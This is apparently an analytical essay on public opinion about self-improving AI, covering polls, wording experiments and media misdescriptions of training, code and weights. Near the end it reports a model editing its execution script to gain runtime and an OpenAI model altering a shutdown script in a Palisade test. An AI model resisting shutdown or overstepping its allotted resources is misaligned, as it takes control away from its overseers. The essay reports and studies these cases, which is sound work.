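Two people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed show that beliefs about AI can be only loosely connected to worries about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* and said of AI, "It's going to evolve." But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, said that once the ball is rolling, AI "progresses fast on its own". She may believe in runaway self-improvement, though she added that the same is true of everything else. Either way, the speed didn't bother her.

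### How the options change the answer

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternative offered. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. When asked to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails.

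Other polls fall between these results or above them. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. In a February poll for FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A campaigner could therefore quote 21%, 30%, 63% or 69% from a real poll as the share of Americans who want to stop.

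A voter can consistently prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no action. That would explain both of AIPI's results, so these differences don't prove that people lack real opinions. But a percentage for "support for a ban" means little without the alternative respondents were offered.

Some questions also give respondents the belief they appear to measure. AIPI asked people whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. The question stated the risk as a fact, gave no opposing view and paired the risk with a demand that is hard to object to. Someone who thought the risk was tiny might still have agreed because they wanted Congress to monitor it.

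It is harder to tell whether opinions last. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely changed. But opinions within groups can change a lot even when the total is steady. According to Rutgers, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. This is probably because AI became a partisan subject rather than because either group's understanding of AI changed. Even so, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

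### Polls that mention self-improvement

Bryson Gillette came closer to asking about self-improvement in a 2025 survey. Respondents read a description of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled people and can carry out research projects without human guidance. They then rated six possible risks as reasons not to develop it. One was "systems improving without human permission", which 59% called a good reason and 24% a bad one.

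Self-improvement had the lowest figure of the six risks, although all six were close together. The highest was 64%, for systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways, and the figure for mass unemployment was 61%. Most people were therefore worried about self-improvement when a pollster suggested it, but it didn't stand out from the other risks.

In this phrase, "improving" could mean a product that saves better notes about its users, an agent that edits its scaffold, or a laboratory where AI trains the next model. "Without human permission" suggests disobedience, which fits the coding agent that replaced its own model but few other existing systems. The 59% combines people who had any of these in mind.

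Respondents then read a description of "superhuman" AI that included the ability to improve itself and design better AI systems. They also read that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", because the systems could speed up their own improvement. After this, 64% said that "systems improving beyond human intervention" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

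The rise from 59% to 64% shouldn't be read as the effect of learning about self-improvement, because the second question concerned a more powerful kind of AI and improvement that people can't stop, which is worse than improvement they haven't approved. The description of an intelligence explosion also presented a disputed forecast without mentioning possible bottlenecks, such as chip shortages. But it doesn't seem to have convinced many respondents, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

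On February 19 and 20, 2026, FLI polled 1,004 likely voters on a principle that mentioned self-improvement more directly, but as one of four capabilities. The principle was that nobody should design AI systems able to "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". 62% strongly agreed, 14% somewhat agreed and 18% weren't sure.

Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled question, because it asks about several things but accepts only one answer. A voter who likes self-improving software but doesn't want it to control nuclear weapons has to either support or reject a ban on both. The 76% agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how many people oppose self-improvement.

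The same voters were slightly more supportive of a principle that people must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly, with 83% agreeing and 14% unsure. The longer principle might have received less support because some voters didn't know what "autonomously self-improve" meant, because some didn't mind it, because some want their country's weapons to use AI, or because the principle was longer. Asking four separate questions would have shown which of these reasons mattered.

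The wording also matters for policy. A rule against autonomous self-improvement would, if read broadly, cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the tools around a fixed model, and perhaps an assistant that refines its own notes. A narrow reading would cover only a system that develops its successors without people. A legislator who cites voters' support for the principle will have to choose between these readings, which the voters did not have to do when they agreed with it.

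### Do people who know more worry more?

Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI worried about it more, the opposite of what one would expect if misunderstanding AI made people more afraid of it. It scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do and sorted them into three groups: high (at least 12 correct answers), middle, and low (7 or fewer).

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
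|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Improvement without permission is a good reason not to develop expert-level AI | 69% | 58% | 49% |
| Improvement beyond human intervention is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Expert-level AI should wait for proof that people can control it, or never happen | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Superhuman AI should wait for such proof, or never happen | 72% | 64% | 49% |

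These results are evidence against the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance. But the score measures knowledge of what AI can do, not of how it works. Someone could answer every question correctly while believing that a chatbot consults a database or rewrites its own source code.

The link between the score and worry also comes partly from the choice of questions. At least two of them were about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. People who know that it can will see more danger than people who don't, so those questions measure awareness of risk as much as general knowledge.

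Part of the gap in worry may come from people who had no strong view on anything. Low scorers were less likely than high scorers to accept the risks as reasons against developing AI, but they were also less likely to accept most of the benefits as reasons for it. For example, 68% of low scorers called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. But the two groups differed more on risks than on benefits. For expert-level AI, the average difference was about 18 percentage points on risks and 11 on benefits, and for superhuman AI it was about 25 and 8. A general reluctance to give definite answers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

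High scorers were also older, richer and more likely to be white and to have a college degree. Any of these differences could affect their views, and Bryson Gillette's published comparison doesn't adjust for them.

The results differed again when people rated their own knowledge. Among those who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46% supported unrestricted development. So did 52% of people who worked in AI and 39% of daily users, the latter matching the share among low scorers. People who claim expertise may overestimate it, as the Rutgers results would suggest. Alternatively, people who like AI may use it more, learn about it and go to work in it, and some may have money at stake. A lawmaker could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what informed citizens want, depending on whether a poll tests people's knowledge or asks them to rate it.

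Academic research on support for AI regulation has often looked at explanations other than beliefs about self-improvement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a German survey from 2023. Its analysis controls for education, political orientation and how often people encounter AI, but not for whether they know how it works. The paper cites earlier evidence that support for regulation varies with people's politics, the information they come across and their broader beliefs about AI's effects on society.

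Searchlight's public data would allow a more direct test. Searchlight asked people how they think chatbots work and how they view regulation, and most favoured regulating AI. Mishra broke down the chatbot answers by education, age and use, but not by views on regulation. Anyone with the dataset could check whether people who chose the database answer want more or less regulation than those who chose word prediction, and whether any difference remains after controlling for education, age and party.

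Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the belief caused the opinion. People who distrust technology companies might want stricter rules and also read more about AI, which would help them choose the right answer. To test whether the belief affects the opinion, researchers would have to change what some people believe, leave others alone and compare their opinions afterwards.

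## Experiments on wording, explanation and perceived risk

Researchers test whether a belief or a word changes people's opinions by giving them different texts at random. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a clear difference in their later answers probably comes from the texts. Experiments on AI have varied a system's name, how human it sounds, and what people learn about its dangers or how it works. But most measured trust in a product, and few included questions about laws.

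### The name of the system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer and colleagues, 2022) compared ten names for software that makes or supports decisions, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. But the researchers asked about particular uses of such software, not about the dangers of AI in general. The first version of the paper also appeared before ChatGPT, when people often had only a name to judge by.

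*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found in two studies that people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". But a chatbot is specifically something people talk to, so participants may have been choosing between two products and not just two names.

No experiment appears to have varied the terms "self-improving", "recursive" or "superintelligence" while keeping the rest of a text the same. The closest experiments concern AI that learns or improves. In the five studies of *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), 1,167 participants could use an algorithm's help with a financial or health task, and had a financial incentive to do well. They used the algorithm more when it was labelled "learning", meaning that its predictions got more accurate over time. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*,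 Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 905 participants on tattoo design and other work, and found that people's preference for humans over AI shrank when both had improved over time.

The idea of improvement therefore seems to make AI more attractive as a tool, which counts against the theory that words like "learning" automatically suggest a loss of control. But a person who wants a forecasting tool to get better may still object to AI that improves without permission, as most of Bryson Gillette's respondents did. The results also don't show what participants thought "learning" meant. Some may have pictured engineers retraining the algorithm, while others pictured an algorithm that corrects itself after every mistake. The label could have appealed to both groups.

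### Human-like descriptions

Many critics object to saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because such words could make people trust AI too much or fear it for the wrong reasons. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on trust with 954 people, who each read about fictitious products in either human-like or plain language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like language, although the type of product and the kind of human-like language seemed to matter. The team had no obvious motive to find no effect, since it included Emily Bender, a prominent critic of such language.

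Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also measured fears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they asked Americans for their views on AI before and after having them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on sites such as YouTube. Each set of articles came in two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

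After excluding people who failed a reading test, Hou's team had 718 participants in these four groups. The team compared the groups on 13 outcomes, including whom participants blamed for harm and whether they thought people could lose control of AI or that safety tests work. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether participants thought AI will match human teachers.

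A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if the articles had changed people's views as if they hadn't, and the data on AI's effect on society about 147,000 times as likely. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence, not how far opinions moved. The results show that one reading session can change people's minds, so the human-like wording didn't fail merely because opinions are fixed.

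The experiment's evidence is weaker, however, on fear of losing control, the fear most relevant to self-improvement. The result for the language-model articles alone was inconclusive, and even the catastrophe articles didn't clearly change this fear. The team used different questions about control before and after the reading, which adds noise. Hou and colleagues also point out that human-like language might matter more when people encounter it every day for years.

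Some studies do find effects. Lin cites user studies in which human-like interface features changed how accurate or risky people judged a system to be. For *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026), Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger gave 862 people in Germany an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Each version emphasised either progress or risk, and described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm and empathetic), machine-like terms (precise and objective), or neither. People trusted AI more after reading the progress version, and machine-like wording raised trust further. In a second experiment, 868 people talked to either Kai, a chatbot with a human avatar and a warm style, or InfoBot, which had a chip icon and a factual style. Kai gave people a stronger sense of talking to someone, which indirectly improved their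 opinion of it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. "Precise" and "objective" are compliments, so readers who trust a chatbot described as precise may be responding to a claim about its quality, whereas Hou's team tried to change the language without changing the claims. A conversation with Kai is also a much stronger cue than a verb in an article. Silva Luna and colleagues call their effects modest, and they loosened their rule for excluding careless respondents after recruiting for the first experiment, because the original rule would have removed about three quarters of the participants. Hou's experiment is the better guide for news articles and speeches about AI, and it suggests that replacing "thinks" with "computes" would have little immediate effect on readers' opinions.

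### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on AI risk tested the effect of what a text warns about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. All participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about threats to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

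The table compares people who saw the existential-risk headlines with the control group. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for values below 0.05. The adjusted values account for the number of tests.

| Judgement | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
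| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, so the experiments give little support to the theory that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

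The clearest effect was on the question about capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Someone who gives a higher answer may think that AI could destroy humanity in principle without expecting it to. The second study also measured support for AI governance, but the article reports no results for it.

The headlines also did not correct or create a mistaken belief about how AI works. A persuasive warning can make readers more worried even if they still picture a chatbot as a database. Human-like language may add to this worry by making dangerous AI easier to imagine, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the subject, reports that researchers have yet to establish its causal role.

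Concern does not always lead to action either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that people respond better to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. The team tested messages on 1,063 respondents. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, but Trippenbach's team wants to help campaigners and studies a different question, which is what gets people involved.

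### Teaching people how models work

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, taught people how language models are trained by having them play the part of one. Players guessed the next word, imitated sample answers and then chose between pairs of responses, while the screen showed their error or reward changing. The control group watched a video about the history of AI. The experiment, run in December 2025, had 274 American participants.

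The game raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy to 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The game taught players how a model gets its weights, but it didn't reduce trust detectably more than the control group's history lesson did. Fan's team suggests that trust fell in both groups because both lessons mentioned AI's limitations.

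Participants then met an AI agent that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The game reduced the agent's odds of success by 42%. An agent that persuaded half of the control group, for example, would persuade about 37% of the players. The true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The game also included examples of manipulation, so players may have resisted because they had just seen the tricks rather than because they understood AI training.

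A simple warning might have some of the same effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their beliefs. According to the title, this helped protect them against political persuasion.

Average trust can also stay the same while people get better at judging when to trust AI. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which lessons led people to rely on a model when it performed well and to hold back when its output was doubtful or wrong. Another study in the review linked general digital literacy to more trust in medical AI, but AI literacy to less. Teachers who want the public to judge AI accurately shouldn't expect their lessons to make everyone more worried or everyone less worried.

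None of these lessons tested opinions about regulation. A pilot by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate social issues, comes closer. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five short definitions and then rated the statements again. Their understanding improved, and 21% said it had changed. But everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement could have come from rating the same statements twice.

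In the first main experiment, 1,557 adults read one of six messages or none. Two of the messages defined AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, and one of these added that it "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Comparing the two isolates the effect of a single correction, which is rare in experiments on AI. Participants also said whether they thought AI needs human input and whether they supported eight policies, such as independent audits of training data and a federal department of AI.

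But these policies mostly concern data, and four of the six messages were about bias. Even a large effect on support for audits would not show whether people fear self-improving AI because they misunderstand it. The experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, before most people had used chatbots much. FrameWorks also counted the belief that AI can develop consciousness as a misconception, though that is disputed.

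### From trust in a product to support for a law

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that trust and perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down or banning some of it, moderately to strongly. This gives some reason to expect support for regulation to rise when trust falls, but the links are correlations and depend on whom people trust. Trust in government and trust in industry were related to policy views in different directions, and both were distinct from trust in AI itself. A friendlier description of a chatbot might raise trust in the chatbot without changing opinions of its maker.

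People also seem to think about different things when they judge a product and a policy. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the polling firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults on October 30, 2025, whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had in mind. Of those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People were not assigned to these groups, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention society. Still, someone can like ChatGPT's help with emails and want strict rules for OpenAI without contradicting themselves.

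A randomised experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that a fact about how a company behaves had a large effect. Members of the public imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, then rated the project.

| Version | Participants | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 250 | 42% | 34% |
| Company has no safeguards | 258 | 21% | 60% |
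| Company has safeguards | 260 | 48% | 30% |

With groups of this size, the 7-point rise in support could be due to chance, but the 21-point fall is too large for that. Approval of an imaginary project is an imperfect measure of support for a law, but a closer one than trust in a chatbot's answers. The result suggests that people care more about what developers do than about the verbs in a description.

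Researchers have begun to measure views on regulation directly. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a survey experiment registered in June 2026, includes an index of support for AI-specific rules. Participants are assigned to watch one of three videos and to receive different information about capital. Most of the other outcomes concern jobs, income and redistribution, so the experiment would test economic beliefs about AI, which may well matter more to voters than beliefs about model weights.

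### Why a common mistake can have a small effect

In Searchlight's survey, 72% of respondents chose something other than word prediction when asked how a chatbot answers questions. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that correcting this belief lowered support for some rule by 5 percentage points among the people who held it, and changed nothing among the rest:

change in total support = 0.72 × 5 = 3.6 points

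If 60% of the public supported the rule before, 56.4% would support it afterwards. That could decide a close referendum, but it would make little difference to the large majority that Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards. The effect would be smaller in practice, because not everyone would accept the correction. If half of the people with the mistaken belief did, total support would fall by 1.8 points.

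The effects could also cancel out, because a correction might worry some people and reassure others. If equal numbers moved 5 points in each direction, total support would stay the same even though many people had changed their views.

The 5-point figure is invented, and the real effect could be larger. If the correction moved believers by 30 points, total support would change by 21.6 points. The share of people who hold a belief is therefore weak evidence of its influence on policy until someone measures how much their opinions depend on it.

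An experiment needs about 3,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 3.6 points on a yes-or-no question where opinion is split nearly evenly. Fan's experiment had 274 people in total, and even Hoes and Gilardi's largest had only about 1,200 in each group. A small experiment that finds no effect on policy opinion therefore does not rule out an effect of this size.

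### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether confusing training with self-modification, or code with weights, changes people's support for rules on self-improving AI. Researchers could test this directly by first asking people what has to change for an AI to improve itself. A week later, when the question was no longer fresh, everyone would read the same description of an agent that rewrites the software around a model with fixed weights. Half would see it under the headline "self-improving AI" and half under "AI edits its own tools". Half of each group would also get a short lesson on code and weights, while the others would get a passage of the same length on the history of computing.

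The lesson would have to explain that a model can't edit its weights as easily as it can edit a text file, but that changes to the surrounding software can still make it more capable. If it mentioned only the first point, it would reassure people as well as inform them, and nobody could tell whether the reassurance or the information had changed their answers.

Participants would then explain what had changed in the system and rate, in separate questions, how likely and how serious any harm would be. They would also judge specific rules, such as repeating safety tests after major changes to the software, or banning AI that improves itself. Each rule would need a fixed alternative, because support for a ban in AIPI's poll depended heavily on the alternative offered.

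If the confusion affects policy opinions, the lesson should correct people's explanations and change their views on the rules, mainly among those who were wrong at the start. If views changed just as much among people who already understood the difference, the lesson's tone would be the more likely cause. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted. About 6,000 participants would be enough to detect a 3.6-point effect of the headline or the lesson, since each comparison splits the whole sample in half. Testing whether the lesson weakens the headline's effect by 3.6 points would take about four times as many.

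## How forums and news reports describe self-improvement

Many people read about AI in headlines and forum posts. These texts show which mistaken descriptions of self-improvement are circulating, and sometimes who started them, but not how many readers believe them.

### What researchers have counted

No published study seems to have counted how often writers confuse training with self-modification, or code with weights. Four large studies of what people write about AI come closest. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examined newspapers and Twitter and included interviews with AI professionals. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) followed a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how different media describe language models in health. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues,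 2024) measured anthropomorphic language in research papers and headlines.

| Study | Texts | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles; 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts | January 2018 to June 2024 (tweets to April 2023) | Software grouped related words into topics, and the researchers labelled them |
| Dai and colleagues | 137,154 posts by 89,346 users | December 2022 to November 2025 | Software found recurring features, and a language model labelled the posts |
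| Zhou and colleagues | 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts | December 2022 to December 2024 | A language model labelled the texts, and people checked a sample of 100 |
| Cheng and colleagues | About 657,000 abstracts of research papers; 13,719 news headlines | 2007 to 2023 | A language model predicted whether "it" or a human pronoun fitted each sentence |

On the ChatGPT forum, people mostly discussed using the product. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it didn't work as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Of the 86 recurring features of posts that Dai's team analysed, 80 concerned everyday adoption or emotional engagement, so self-improvement was probably never a major subject there. But a belief can be common even if few people write about it. People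 tend to post about what strikes them as new or upsetting, and someone who has always assumed that ChatGPT learns from every chat has no reason to mention it.

Zhou's team found that 31% of the YouTube videos explained how language models generate text, compared with less than 3% of the texts from each of the other sources, including 1.1% on Reddit and 0.2% on TikTok. Even if the labelling had missed half of the explanations, Reddit's share would be only about 2%. The shortage of explanations outside YouTube may be one reason so few of Searchlight's respondents knew that chatbots predict words. However, the study covered only health, and a story about a diet app, for example, doesn't have to explain how the app's model works.

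Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated, as Dai's team notes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), another study of Reddit, adds that AI may have written some of the posts and that researchers can't reliably identify which. News coverage of AI differs by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes a "cautionary bias" in North American stories.

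How often a phrase appears doesn't show how it affects readers. Anthis and colleagues argue that a warning can lose its second half as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes "superintelligence is coming", which may excite investors instead of slowing anyone down. They cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading opponent of building such AI, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. But the researchers did not measure the effects of any phrase, so their account is plausible but supported only by an anecdote.

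### Human-like language in papers and headlines

To measure human-like language, Cheng's team removed the name of a technology from a sentence and had a language model predict which pronoun would fill the gap. The score compares two probabilities:

score = ln (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

If "he", "she" and similar words have a total probability of 0.30 and "it" and similar words 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means both are equally likely. In a random sample the average was −3.28, meaning a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. Most sentences therefore described technology as a thing. Two of the researchers also judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they thought described technology as human-like tended to score higher.

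Headlines used more human-like language than the papers they reported on. Between 2007 and 2023, such language increased significantly in the papers but not in the headlines. Among the papers, those about language models scored highest. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extended the analysis to newer papers and found that the rise had continued. The findings about headlines cover only stories that cited a research paper, because Cheng's team did not collect general AI news.

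"Learn" was one of the verbs most typical of human-like sentences in the papers, and Zhou's team found the same in writing about health. But "learn" is also the ordinary technical word for what a network does in training, and the score doesn't distinguish this usage from a belief that the network studies as a person would. People who label forum posts by hand face the same problem with a sentence like "it learned my name".

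### One name for several kinds of learning

In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* described models that "can learn as they go" and said that this was "known technically as recursive self-improvement". Learning after release is usually called continual learning, and it does not necessarily help anyone build better AI. For example, a factory camera can adapt to new products without designing a better camera. Conversely, a laboratory could achieve recursive self-improvement with models whose weights never change after release, if each model built the next one.

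Axios quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that Google was looking into models that "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. This describes continual learning well and doesn't mention recursion, so the "recursive" label seems to have come from Axios. The article also put two different processes under the same name. It said that AlphaZero used "this approach", although AlphaZero learned during training, and it cited OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher.

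This confusion can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Some might expect runaway progress from a chatbot that adapts to its users. Others might use one for a month, notice nothing alarming and conclude that recursive self-improvement is harmless.

*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, September 19, 2026), an Associated Press explainer, was more careful. It explained that some companies count any help from AI in improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others mean AI doing the work fully autonomously. But its first sentence described models "teaching themselves autonomously", which suggests that a model runs its own training.

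The explainer also reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Anthropic meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. This is closer to carrying out an order than to deciding what to build. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI risks, points out that a growing share of work done by AI does not demonstrate a sustained process in which each improvement makes further improvement easier.

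Two experts in the explainer used the term for different things. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use existing models to write code for new ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, used it to mean full autonomy, and called pursuing that "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". They may disagree about the danger, but their statements don't contradict each other.

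Fortune also ran the same text as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). The headline on the page correctly applied Aguirre's remark to "full autonomy". The shorter title for browser tabs omitted those words, so Aguirre seemed to be condemning everything called recursive self-improvement, including what Thickstun said had been happening for years. Both titles called Aguirre a physics professor, and only the article itself mentioned the campaign group.

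### "AI is code, and AI can code"

Richard Socher, who was starting a company to work on self-improving AI, gave Axios a slogan in the same January article: "AI is code, and AI can code." It invites an argument by equivocation:

1. AI is code.
2. AI can write code.
3. So AI can write AI.

The first premise is true of the training code and the scaffold but not of the weights, so an AI that can write code can't simply write a new model. Socher did add the condition that someone has to close the loop "in a correct way", but people are likely to leave that out when they repeat the slogan.

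Computer scientists can make the same mistake. In July 2026, James McDermott and a colleague at the University of Galway argued in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that because language models are "made using computer code", people can program them to improve themselves, and that the models can "inspect, edit and improve the code". The South African site Stuff republished the article.

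The conclusion is partly true, since models do edit training code and scaffolds, but it doesn't follow from the reason given. A digital photograph is also made using computer code. Editing the camera's software may improve the next photograph, but it doesn't change the ones already taken. Better training code likewise improves the next model but doesn't change the current model's weights.

The article corrected much of this impression four paragraphs later, saying that each cycle takes months or years because people have to approve the changes and training is slow. But News Arena India's *Will recursive self-improvement spark AI superintelligence?* (2026), a July 13 republication of the piece, used the mistaken sentence as the caption of its main picture, so someone who only glanced at the page would have seen the error without the correction.

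The two computer scientists wanted governments to jointly restrict some AI research and to inspect AI companies. They argued that an unreleased model could improve quickly and escape human control. That argument does not depend on the sentence about computer code.

Reporters also blur the difference between code and weights when they have room for only a short definition. In April, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) described a model's weights as "the bit of code" at the core of its identity. Readers could easily picture a short text that a programmer, or the model, could open and revise. The Der Spiegel article (2026) that described AI experimenting with its own program code also reported that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line. From that detail, readers can see how far the process is from running by itself, even if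 they never learn what a weight is.

### Models that "rewrote their own code"

The phrase "its own code" has caused the most confusion in stories about tests. In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that carries out research projects with language models. Sakana AI's paper *The AI Scientist* listed "modifying and launching its own execution script!" among the system's unexpected actions. The system had edited code for an experiment, partly to get more time. Sakana's released software keeps the experiment file, which the model is supposed to edit, separate from the program that runs the whole system, so the model had probably edited its assigned experiment rather than the system's own code.

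The technology site Ars Technica reported the story, and Slashdot users discussed it under the headline *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*. Slashdot quoted a version of the article that said the system had begun "modifying its own code". CIRICS's *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code* and NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) both have the system "attempting to modify" the code, and the CIRICS copy specifies "its own experiment code". The milder wording in these copies suggests that the editors revised the article, but the Slashdot discussion kept the stronger wording.

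One Slashdot user replied that "this is how you get Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and another said humanity was doomed. These comments may have been jokes, which a researcher could mislabel as fear of AI. A third user asked whether the model had access to code that "affects its own operation", which the headline should have made clear. Ars Technica rightly concluded from the case that AI can do damage without being self-aware if people let it run code unsupervised.

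A similar phrase spread in June 2025. In a test by Palisade Research, a nonprofit laboratory, an OpenAI model had altered a file in its test environment, one that would have shut it down. AllSides (2025), a site that collects articles from different political sides, carried the opening of a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in which Judd Rosenblatt wrote that the model "rewrote its own code". Two sentences later, he described the altered file as a simple script that the researchers had supplied.

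Others repeated the claim without mentioning the script. Outsource Accelerator's *Concerns raised as AI models rewrite their own code to avoid shutdown* cited Rosenblatt's piece but described several models, rather than one, as "independently rewriting their code". The blog Joe.My.God. introduced a Straight Arrow News report with the headline *“Sentient” Chatbot Rewrote Own Code To Defy Orders* (2025). The report described the model as changing its "scripted responses", which suggests a chatbot that follows prewritten answers. The headline also called the chatbot sentient, though in quotation marks.

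These stories exaggerate the model's ability to change itself, but the behaviour was still worth reporting. A system that interferes with its own shutdown is a safety problem whether the shutdown mechanism is inside the model or in a separate file. The exaggeration may lead readers to dismiss that problem when they learn that the model didn't rewrite itself.

### Reassuring descriptions

Mistakes that make AI sound safer are just as easy to find. On July 25, 2026, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Six days later, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that experts say we are not. According to its subheading, AI cannot yet "learn" on the run or make itself smarter.

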